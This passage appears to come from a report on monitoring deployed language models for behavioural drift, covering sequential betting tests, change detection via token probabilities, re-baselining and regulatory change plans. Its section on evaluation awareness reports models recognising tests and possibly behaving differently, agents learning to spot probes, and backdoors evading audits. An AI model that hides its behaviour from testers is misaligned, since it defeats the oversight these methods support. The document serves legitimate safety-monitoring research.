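
A test that works well for one model can produce more false alarms than a developer can handle when it is run on a thousand. At a 5% significance level, testing 1,000 unchanged copies once each yields about 50. In about half of those, the copy will seem to have improved, and in the other 25 or so it will seem to have become more dangerous.

The developer could demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% threshold by 1,000, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the copies below 5%. In the example of a rise from 2% to 4%, the test would then need about 3,500 answers per version instead of 1,140. That increase is manageable if the test is automated, but it is a lot of extra work if people have to label the answers.

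Checking a single copy repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. A tester who collects answers in batches will be tempted to check after each batch and stop as soon as the result is significant. With ten evenly spaced checks, an ordinary 5% test used this way raises a false alarm on an unchanged model about 19% of the time. Fixing the number of answers in advance avoids this, but the tester must then keep collecting answers even when the model is plainly broken, and can't collect more when the evidence is nearly conclusive.

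### A bet against "no change"

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, proposed a test whose result can be checked after every answer. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each prompt that the two versions of the model behave differently. If they behave the same, the bets are fair and the gambler has no reliable way to grow rich, so the gambler's winnings serve as evidence of a difference.

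Each round goes as follows:

1. The tester sends the same prompt to the baseline and to the current version.
2. A scoring program, such as a toxicity classifier, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Call the scores *b* for the baseline and *b*′ for the current version.
3. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a stake. It has learned from earlier rounds which scores are typical of which version, but it has not seen this round.
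4. The tester multiplies the wealth by the betting score, *S* = [1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)] / exp(ε).
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the tester declares a change. With α at 5%, that means a wealth of 20. Otherwise φ trains on the new scores and the next round begins.

Suppose ε is zero, so the divisor is 1, and each answer is either harmless (0) or harmful (1). Early rounds suggest that the current version is more harmful than the baseline, so φ gives harmless answers a stake of 0.2 and harmful ones −0.2. If both versions respond alike, the wealth doesn't change. If only the current version gives a harmful answer, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4, and if only the baseline does, it is multiplied by 0.6. When the two models are identical, these last two outcomes are equally likely, and their factors average to 1. If the current version is worse, the gains outnumber the losses. Nine gains and no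 losses take the wealth past 20, but if there are losses, nine more gains than losses may not be enough, because one gain and one loss together shrink the wealth.

The tester can check after every prompt and still keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 1 in 20. If the gambler always quits on reaching 20, the average final wealth is at least 20 times the chance of ever getting there. Fair bets can't raise that average above the starting wealth of 1, so the chance is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

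The tolerance, ε, allows for shifts too small to matter. Dividing by exp(ε) reduces the gambler's wealth each round, by about 1% if ε is 0.01. After a hundred rounds in which both versions respond alike, the wealth falls to 37% of its earlier value. It will reach 20 only if the versions differ enough to outweigh these reductions. Formally, ε is the largest gap in average stakes that any permitted network could find between two versions that count as unchanged. For harmful-or-harmless scores, that gap is always smaller than the difference between the two versions' rates of harmful responses.

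The test can be this flexible without needing many answers. In the example of 2% and 4%, a gambler who knew the best stake from the start would reach 20 after about 860 prompts on average. A real test takes longer because the network has to learn its stakes, but it stops early when the shift is larger than expected.

In the main experiments, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training of three small models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and saved ten checkpoints of each while doing so. Their test compared the toxicity of each checkpoint with that of the original model, using up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, the test detected a change in even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for more distant ones. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks. With a small tolerance, the test detected a rise in toxicity in every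 case. The largest rise came from a mixture of code description, stereotype detection and sentence rewriting, and it exceeded that of a model someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

The experiment compared the betting test's false alarms with those of a standard test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch. The standard test wrongly reported a change in 8.3% of runs (2 of 24) for two of the three models, while the betting test never exceeded 4.2% (1 of 24) for any model. With so few false alarms to compare, the experiment is much weaker evidence than the mathematical proof.

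Choosing the tolerance, ε, takes judgment. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set it to the distance between Llama 3 under two different sampling settings, so that only a larger shift would count. In a translation experiment, they used the distance between plain prompts and prompts with examples. Both choices are sensible, but ε is itself an estimate. When it was close to the true distance for one of the fine-tuned models, 3 of 24 runs produced a false alarm. A tolerance also lets small losses build up if each version is compared only with the one before, as *TAME* (2026) found for self-improving systems.

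The test detects a change in scores but not whether they got better or worse. In the translation experiment, it correctly raised an alarm over a better translator. Richter and colleagues also warn that it will miss isolated changes such as backdoors, because random prompts seldom trigger them. The fishing-trip model that Dubiński and colleagues trained would probably pass the test. Even if the gambler's wealth stays below 20, the model may have drifted, because the gambler may not have played long enough to detect it.

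### Later sequential tests

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a method that lets the auditor choose each question based on earlier answers and stop at any time, while still controlling the rate of false alarms. This is better suited to finding isolated failures than random prompts are, though the auditor still has to think of the right question.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the labelling needed by comparing a model's answers before and after an update. Where the answers are the same, the model can't have got worse. So if they differ on 1% of inputs, we know without any labels that the error rate can't have risen by more than 1 percentage point. People label only a sample of the inputs where the answers differ. Over more than 14,000 simulated audits, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels, and the rest needed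 a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. The method works for classifiers and other systems with fixed answers. Two chatbots almost never produce the same paragraph, and Balachandran excludes open-ended answers scored by a judge.

Free text is possible in the method of Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. It also gives the verdict missing from the test of Richter and colleagues, because it decides whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. An AI judge first predicts, for every prompt, whether the new version did better or worse than the old. People then label prompts one at a time, and each label gives an estimate of the change in accuracy:

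*Z* = μ + (*Y* − *m*) / *r*

Here μ is the judge's average prediction over all prompts. *Y* is the human verdict on the chosen prompt, which is 1 if only the new version was right, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 otherwise. The judge's prediction for that prompt is *m*, and *r* is how often the method picks it relative to picking at random. The second term corrects for the judge's errors, so the estimate is right on average even when the judge is biased. Four simulated gamblers bet on these estimates, each against a different claim about the size of the change. Labelling stops when their winnings provide enough evidence to reach a conclusion about the change.

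Zhou and colleagues show that saving human labels for prompts on which the judge is unsure can backfire. If people almost never check the confident predictions, a single confident mistake would count so heavily that the gamblers must keep every bet small. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the usual rule for concentrating labels on uncertain prompts needed over nine times as many labels as their method, and random labelling without a judge needed over five times as many. None of the methods compared reached a wrong decision on the real data. In simulations with free text, their method took between 128 and 1,535 labels per decision.

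All of these experiments measured whether answers were right or wrong. In many cases a refusal can also be judged right or wrong, so the same mathematics should apply, but nobody has yet shown how many labels it takes to track a harmful behavior that occurs in 2% of replies.

Betting tests also help with the thousand copies. The developer can combine the wealth from separate tests using a procedure called e-Benjamini–Hochberg, which Zhou and colleagues recommend for evaluating many updates. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. To keep that share below 5% among 1,000 copies, the developer can report ten copies if each has a wealth of at least 2,000, whereas a single copy would need 20,000. The guarantee holds even if the tests depend on each other, as they will when every copy faces the same probes and judge. A related procedure,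 e-LOND, does the same for updates that arrive one after another.

### Models that recognise a test

These statistical methods don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use in 746 records of conversations and agent tasks. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, but several releases have since overtaken it, so current models can probably do better.

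To track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, developers usually search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, typically give the rate of such remarks. That rate is only a lower bound on how often the model recognises tests, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues point out that models without a reasoning phase mention tests less than 1% of the time, though nothing suggests that they are unaware of being tested.

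Researchers disagree about whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with differing results. In one set, remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. In another, such remarks made Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third, reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. The effect seems to depend on the model and the behavior, so a tester can't assume it is absent. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

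A model's habit of behaving well in tests distorts measurements of drift less if the habit is steady than if it changes. If a model always halves its harmful answers when it recognises a probe, it looks safer than it is both before and after adapting, but a rise in harm still shows at half its size. If adaptation makes the model better at spotting probes, its measured harm can fall while its real harm grows. An agent with a memory store could get better at spotting probes just by saving notes on those it has seen, which is a reason to block writes to its memory during tests.

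Kaplan checked his own data for signs that the model answered differently when it recognized a test. Two AI judges rated his probes 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. Answers to the stems that looked most like tests drifted no more than answers to the others. When he filled the prompt with 100 harmful medical exchanges, the model mentioned being tested in its responses to 75% of the probes, yet its answers didn't shift. These results are reassuring about accidental drift, but they aren't evidence about a model that hides its behavior on purpose, which Kaplan didn't test. Questions taken from real use would be harder to recognize as tests, but using them requires collecting what users typed.

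### Reading internal states

Someone with access to the weights can bypass the answers and measure the model's internal activity. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are one way to do it. Researchers record the activity in one layer while the model produces responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and responses that don't. The direction that separates the two sets is the trait's vector, *v*. To monitor a copy, they give both versions the same prompts and calculate

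shift = average of [*h*′(*x*) − *h*(*x*)] · *v*

where *h*(*x*) is the baseline's activity on prompt *x* and *h*′(*x*) the copy's. A large positive shift means that the copy has moved towards the trait. Kaplan took his internal readings with code from a related method, trait-space monitoring by Nghiem and colleagues. By his account, their monitor separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on kinds of data it had not seen before.

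In Kaplan's study, the readings rose with the dose while the reasoning model's answers stayed the same, but the readings were poor at showing what had changed. Training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, though the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse on self-interest. A monitor with a fixed alarm level would have gone off for both kinds of training. Telling them apart requires comparing the model with a second copy fine-tuned on matched harmless data, which an operator can make but an outsider usually can't. Two training runs on the same data also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, so a small movement may come from the random seed.

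Testers with internal access can also partly counter a model's ability to recognize tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers could detect from a model's activity whether it was in a test-like situation, and altering that signal changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. A tester could suppress the signal and run the probes again. Kaplan describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

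These readings require access to the model's weights. A company that fine-tunes and hosts a customer's model has that access and could take the readings without seeing any conversations. The original developer usually can't once somebody else trains or runs the copy. If an agent drifts through its memory store, readings taken without its notes in the prompt would show no change. For testers who can only send requests, Kaplan suggests switching off the model's reasoning as a substitute, where the service allows it. In his experiments, this recovered much of what the internal readings showed.

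## When to test again and against which baseline

A statistical test can show whether two versions of a model behave differently. Someone still has to decide when to run it, which earlier version to compare against and what to do about the result. Re-baselining means repeating the baseline tests on the current system and deciding whether its behavior becomes the new reference. If a monitor replaces the reference too readily, a model can get much worse through a series of small changes that each pass the test.

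### The re-baselining procedure

The developer records the original baseline before release. It contains the probes, the model's answers and whatever a tester needs to repeat the test under the same conditions: the model version, its instructions, the contents of its memory store, whether reasoning was on, and the program that scored the answers. It also helps to keep the original model available, because the stored answers cover only the old probes and a tester who adds a new one has to run it on the original model too. Anyone who uses GPT-4.1 as a baseline will no longer be able to do this when OpenAI shuts the model down in January 2027.

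Each later round then follows the same steps:

1. A trigger starts the round. It can be a date, a number of updates or an alarm.
2. The operator makes a fixed copy of the current system, including its memory store, and blocks new memories during the test.
3. The tester runs the probes on this copy and compares the answers with the original reference and with the last accepted version.
4. The operator accepts the current version, rolls back to an earlier one or investigates further.

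When the operator accepts a new version, it replaces the last accepted version as the baseline, but the original reference stays on file. The operator can roll back only if it has saved the earlier weights, instructions and memories. While a newer version is under investigation, the last accepted version is safer to run, but the newer one may already have been serving users for weeks.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for the comparison:

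*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces for request *x*, such as an answer, a refusal, a referral to a person or permission for an action. *D* is the share of requests whose outcome type changes from one version to the next. It includes changes that cancel out in an average. If 3% of requests switch from refusal to answer and another 3% switch the other way, the refusal rate stays the same but *D* is 6%. The comparison also identifies the requests that changed, so the tester knows which ones to read.

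*D* misses any change in content that leaves the type of outcome the same, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that still answers every dosage question but now gets them wrong would have a *D* of zero. *D* is above zero for an unchanged model that refuses a borderline request only some of the time, so the tester should run one version twice to measure *D* when nothing has changed. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. The permanent set keeps results comparable over the years, and the fresh set includes nothing the system could have learned from earlier rounds.

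### Getting access to the adapted copy

The original developer often wants to test a copy that it doesn't hold. If the operator sells access to the copy, the developer can send probes as an ordinary customer without the operator's cooperation, as Moonshot could with Cursor's Composer. But a new account usually starts with an empty memory store, so the probes test the shared weights and instructions and miss whatever has built up in individual users' stores. An operator that recognised the account could also treat it differently.

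The developer can instead send the probes and the scoring program to the operator, who runs them and returns only the scores. This suits a law firm or a closed network because no client's text leaves the building. The developer must then trust that the operator tested the right copy, though remote attestation partly solves this problem. The operator also sees the probes, which may accidentally end up in its training data, so the developer should hold some back for later rounds.

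An outside evaluator can work under a confidentiality agreement or a security clearance and report only the result, but one visit is not enough for a system that keeps learning. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez points out that auditors of such a system would need continuing access to its training data, weights and update process. That is a lot to ask of an operator who runs the model privately to protect its data.

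### Choosing a trigger

Retesting on a fixed schedule is easiest to administer, and an outsider can do it without knowing anything about the updates. But drift that starts just after a test can go unnoticed until the next one. Composer, with its five-hour cycle, could go through more than 140 versions between monthly tests.

Scheduling tests by the number of updates ties them to the amount of change. An operator might test after every tenth training run or every thousandth new memory. Tests should be more frequent at the start, because damage often comes early, as Cao and colleagues found with fine-tuning. But this schedule counts all updates equally, and a single refund was enough to change the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated. The original developer also doesn't know the count unless the operator reports it.

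The third option is an alarm, a cheap check that runs every hour or day and starts the full tests when something seems to have changed. Full tests are too expensive to run that often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking token probabilities

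Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some services return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues use these log probabilities to detect changes in a model. They send the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log probabilities.

The prompt has nothing to do with any behavior that a monitor cares about. It works because fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its output on every prompt. However, the numbers also fluctuate when the model hasn't changed, because servers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different machines. The method therefore compares averages:

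1. Collect *N* readings from each of two periods.
2. For each token *i*, average its log probability in each period. Call the averages *a*ᵢ and *a*′ᵢ.
3. Calculate *S*, the average of |*a*ᵢ − *a*′ᵢ| over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the 2*N* readings into two random groups many times and calculate *S* for each shuffle. If hardly any shuffle gives an *S* as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

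To measure how sensitive this test is, Chauvin and colleagues altered each of five small open models in 58 ways, by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. With ten readings per version, the test reached an AUROC of 0.915, where guessing gives 0.5. A test that asked 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and one that compared longer passages of text reached 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the passages. The $0.14 covers one reading an hour, so confirming a change takes several hours.

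The test could detect ordinary fine-tuning after a single training step on one example. It did much worse with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the model's own. One LoRA step changed the weights of the smallest model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. Commercial fine-tuning jobs usually involve far more training than these experiments and should be easier to detect, but the test might miss an operator who attaches lightly trained added weights.

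Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models, every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. In June and July 2025, before the monitoring was complete, they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, it is unclear how many of the 37 changes were real.

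The method works only where a service returns log probabilities. In 2025, 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software, so Chauvin and colleagues recommend using it to trigger deeper tests.

### Inputs on which a model is almost undecided

A later method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, built it around "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely next token.

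Suppose the model gives these two tokens the scores *z*₁ and *z*₂. The ratio of their probabilities is then

exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses. If the scores are tied, the model writes each token half the time. Now suppose that a little fine-tuning raises *z*₁ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the ratio becomes 1.01, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes about 22,000, so the model writes the same token practically every time, and a handful of answers is enough. On a prompt where one token already leads by a wide margin, the same change has no visible effect at low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result: as *T* approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect on a tied prompt and ever harder on any other.

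Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like ties. To find prompts that produce them, B3IT sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Every later check sends each of the five three times and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the reference.

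B3IT detected changes to nine small models with an AUROC of 0.90, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best alternative that used only the models' text output scored 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they counted models that had to reason first. On two other endpoints, the service hid the model's reasoning, so they couldn't see the first token it produced. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had begun redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model. The notice is better confirmation than the earlier study obtained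 for any of its 37 suspected changes.

Border inputs differ from model to model, and a prompt stops being one once a change makes the model favor one output. A monitor therefore has to search for new border inputs after each change it detects. Each search costs about half a cent per endpoint.

### Alarms on a system that is meant to change

If Cursor updated Composer every five hours, this kind of alarm could go off about 1,750 times a year. Nearly all of the alarms would be correct, but they wouldn't help anyone decide when to run the full tests.

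These alarms work best where nothing should change. An operator on a closed network could use one to check that it is still running the model it approved. If a system learns only through its memory store, an alarm on requests sent with an empty store would mean that somebody had altered the weights, the instructions or the server. This check would probably have revealed the unrequested retraining in Irregular's experiments, but not the customer-service agent's refund lesson, which was stored in memory.

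Even when a system retrains constantly, evaluators can compare an alarm with the operator's list of updates. A change with no matching entry needs investigating. After a rollback, the readings should return to their earlier values, which gives an outsider an easy way to check that the operator made the rollback it promised.

### Small losses that add up

Monthly tests can miss small losses, just as checks on successive fine-tuning jobs can. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests at release. Its operator tests it every month against the previous month's version and tolerates a fall of one percentage point. If the model loses exactly one point a month, it passes every test while the losses add up.

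| Months after release | Harmful requests refused | Fall since last month | Fall since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | – | – |
| 1 | 97% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 96% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 6 | 92% | 1 point | 6 points |
| 12 | 86% | 1 point | 12 points |

The model passes all twelve tests, yet after a year it carries out 14% of harmful requests, up from 2%. If the operator had applied the same tolerance to the total change since release, rather than to the change since the previous test, the second test would have raised an alarm.

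That assumes perfect measurement. Confirming a fall from 98% to 97% takes about 3,800 answers from each version, so a smaller test could easily miss it in the second month. But the difference from the original version keeps growing, and by the twelfth month about 80 answers are enough to detect it, while the difference from the previous month never gets easier to detect.

A fixed baseline triggers unnecessary alarms when someone changes the model on purpose. If a hospital fine-tunes a model to answer dosage questions that the released version refused, every later comparison with the original will show fewer refusals, and staff may start to ignore the alarm. The operator can avoid this by keeping a separate baseline for each kind of behavior. It approves a new baseline for dosage questions and keeps the original one for weapons, fraud and everything else that nobody asked to change. It should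 decide which baselines to replace before it sees the test results, because afterwards it is tempting to call any change intentional.

Always comparing new versions with the original can also miss the loss of something the system learned later. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, give the example of a robot that succeeds at a task 30% of the time at first, improves to 90% and then falls to 26%. If the test allows a drop of five points from the original, the robot still passes. They propose replacing a task's reference only when the test data show that the new version is at least as good at that task. The reference can then rise but not fall, except for a small, controlled chance of error. For refusals, an operator could use both this rising reference and the original.

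### Approving a stream of updates

Repeated testing causes problems even with a fixed reference. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing, and developers propose 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. Developers who see the test results also learn, deliberately or not, to write updates that pass that test.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) address both problems in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. They study AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion, such as whether two drug products deliver the same dose to the body. The dangerous error is a false yes, and they aim to keep its rate at or below 5% however often the agent changes.

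Their procedure, continual validation, freezes each proposed version and then generates new data sets for which the right answer is no. It runs both the frozen version and a fixed standard analysis on these data. It uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the new version's error rate in each scenario and approves the version only if every limit is at most 4.52%. The data are new each time, so a version can't pass by fitting old test cases.

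The limits also get stricter with each proposal. The risk that update number *r* may use up is

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²*r*²)

where δ is the total risk allowed over the system's lifetime, here 0.5%, and δ₀ is a small part of it reserved for uncertainty about the standard analysis. The sum of 1/*r*² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so the individual risks never add up to more than δ − δ₀, even after infinitely many updates. The tenth update gets a hundredth of the risk that the first one had. This costs less than it might seem, because the number of data sets needed grows only with the logarithm of the update number.

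Sun and colleagues tried the procedure on a drug-study agent and an agent that decides whether to launch new app features. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. Without validation, the false-yes rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the app agent. With validation, the highest rates were 4.5% and 4.4%. The agents still got better at finding real effects. They reached 82% and 96% of what they could have achieved if someone had known each version's true error rate and picked the best safe updates.

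A more obvious rule, accepting any update that proves better at finding real effects, produced false-yes rates of up to 81.7%. An agent that says yes more often finds more real effects, but it also gives more false yeses. The same could happen to a chatbot whose operator approves updates because users are more satisfied. Reusing one fixed set of test cases worked for the app agent, but in four of the 20 drug runs it let through a version above the 5% limit.

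Sun and colleagues say their framework can be extended to other risks for which someone can calculate a valid upper limit. The rate of harmful answers should qualify in principle, but several conditions would be hard to meet. The guarantee covers only the kinds of cases that were simulated, and it assumes the system can't tell a simulated case from a real one, which is doubtful for current chatbots. The system's memory must also stay frozen while a version is in use, so an agent that writes notes after every conversation would have to collect those notes separately and submit them as an update.

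Ma and Wu studied the opposite failure, in which the tests reject useful updates. A checking rule that approves nothing blocks every harmful update but also stops the system from learning. They simulated a simple robot that learns to push objects and gave it ten tasks, one after another. An update had to improve performance on the newest task without reducing success on any earlier task by more than five percentage points. Their rule accepted an update if the evidence showed it met every requirement, rejected it if the evidence showed it failed one, and otherwise deferred the decision.

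The number of trials needed depends heavily on the statistical method. One standard method, which allows for the widest possible variation in the results, needs 4,229 paired trials per comparison to confirm that an old skill is intact, even if the two versions behave identically in every trial. A method that counts only the trials in which the versions differ needs 117. With 2,000 trials available for each decision, the first method approved none of 256 updates, while the second approved 81 (31.6%), none of them bad.

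When approved updates influenced later ones, the better method still missed 60.4% of the rounds in which a good update was available, and the robot ended with a success rate of 59.6%. A robot that practised old tasks alongside new ones, with no checks, reached 100%, whereas one that trained only on the newest task forgot most of what it had learned. Checks therefore reduce performance most where training is already careful. These results come from an easy simulation in which each task had its own adjustable setting, so they are weak evidence of how often a language model's updates would fail.

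Sun and colleagues lost far fewer useful updates than Ma and Wu, probably because their agents' calculations ran as ordinary code and they could simulate as many cases as they needed. Testing a chatbot costs more because each probe needs an answer from the model and a score from a judge. An operator with a small testing budget should expect to defer many good updates, and count them as well as the bad ones.

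### The Oxford proposals

Barez suggests four ways to govern models that learn after release, though he says none is fully developed. One is a drift bound, which requires a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and triggers a new evaluation when it doesn't. Measuring that distance by behavior means comparing the model with a fixed reference. Distance between the weights would be easier to calculate but a poor guide to safety, since Guo and colleagues undid most of one model's refusals with only 100 harmless examples. A bound on behavior can also fail if the tester measures behavior under only one setting, as Kaplan found when he switched a model's reasoning off.

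He also proposes detailed logs of what the model learned from its users. Investigators could use them to trace a sudden change, such as the one after the refund, and to compare alarms with the model's updates. The logs would help less when entries are harmful only in combination, as with the browsing notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. They would also contain users' private conversations.

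Another idea is to build models in which stable components hold the safety behavior and separate components learn. The experiments on memory already test this idea, because an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory store has this structure. Harmless notes led the agents to carry out more harmful requests, even though the weights never changed. Separating the components makes it easy to restore the original system, but it doesn't keep the behavior of the whole system constant.

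Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behavior in real time instead of approving it once. Barez himself raises the main objection, which is that a model that learns from all its conversations also learns from its tests and may learn to pass them. The operator could exclude test conversations from training if it knew which ones they were, but then it could also handle them differently. Keeping the tests secret prevents this, but they then end up in the training data. An evaluator can reduce the effect on later results by using each secret test only once.

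Barez hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will eventually make monitoring less work. After each update, a monitor would check whether the internal features that produce refusals are still there, instead of sampling thousands of prompts. The monitor would have to choose those features carefully, because the models that Cao and colleagues examined could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally even when they complied with most of the harmful ones.

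### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulation already has a procedure for products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a device. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a list of future changes in advance, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI products is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

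A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on new scans, and how often it will make them. The modification protocol sets out the tests for each change and the results it must achieve. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a change is on the list and passes its tests, the manufacturer can introduce it without asking again. If a change fails or isn't on the list, the manufacturer will probably need new permission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

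The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically and for devices that adapt differently to each hospital or patient. It advises manufacturers to set firm limits on automatic updates. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, officials said that plans are optional and that most of the plans the agency had reviewed were for devices using machine learning.

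The law also fixes the reference version. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. The changed version can serve as a reference only after it receives a new clearance. This prevents a chain of comparisons in which each product is measured against one that has changed since it was cleared.

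Regulators elsewhere are adopting similar rules, though not all of them accept such plans yet. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published shared principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which recommends comparing the device with each change against the unchanged device and monitoring the cumulative effect as well. The plan should also include a way to keep any change that fails its tests out of use. The IMDRF expects plans to make applications longer and harder to review, and warns that some countries may not allow changes specific to one hospital or patient. Sun and colleagues suggest that continual validation could supply the statistics for such plans.

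Language models fit this scheme less well than scan readers do. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes within the device's intended use, but a general chatbot has no single intended use. The manufacturer also has to foresee the changes. *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, from the UK regulator MHRA, notes that data and context shape the outputs of many AI systems in ways that are hard to anticipate or trace. An operator that retrains a language model every month could still write its own such plan, with limits for each behavior and the released version as the baseline. The plan would cover the monthly retraining but not a lesson that an agent picks up from one grateful customer, because nobody would have foreseen it.

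## Telemetry and what privacy protection costs

A retesting schedule or a change plan works only if someone knows how the deployed copy behaves. When the copy runs on an operator's machines, the original developer depends on telemetry, the measurements that a deployed system sends back to its developer or another monitor. More detailed telemetry can show more kinds of drift, but it also reveals more about the system's users.

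### What a copy could report

The table runs from the least revealing kind of report to the most revealing.

| What the copy reports | Drift it can show | What it reveals about people |
|---|---|---|
| Version and update counts | None directly, but they show when the copy changed | How heavily someone uses it |
| Results of probes run locally | Changes on the questions in the test | Little, unless personal memories shape the answers |
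| Refusal and tool-use rates | Changes of habit in ordinary use | The kind of work and when it happens |
| Classifier flags | A rise in the kinds of harm the classifier covers | That someone may have discussed weapons, sex or self-harm |
| Summaries | New behavior that nobody wrote a probe for | The subjects of conversations |
| Full conversations | Almost any change in the outputs | Everything the user typed |

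Update counts are useful mainly for deciding when to retest a model. For example, a developer that receives the number of new memories can ask for a retest after every thousand.

Unlike probe results, refusal rates in ordinary use fall when users make fewer harmful requests, even if the model hasn't changed. But such rates can reveal behavior that no probe tests for. By tracking the share of Composer's responses that contained edits, Cursor noticed that the model was avoiding risky edits.

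Classifier flags harm privacy more than they seem to. If 2% of answers are harmful, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, only about a quarter of its flags are correct. The rest cast suspicion on people whose conversations were harmless.

If a better judge becomes available later, a monitor can use it to rescore any full conversations it has kept. This isn't possible with only a count, so the monitor can't correct the old judge's mistakes.

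### What NIST found about visibility and logging

In practice, little of this information reaches the people who could use it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

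Everyone in the supply chain has only some of the information about a model and its use. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the company deploying it monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. The deploying company can't see the model's training data or components. Employers also lack information when staff ask a chatbot work questions through their personal accounts.

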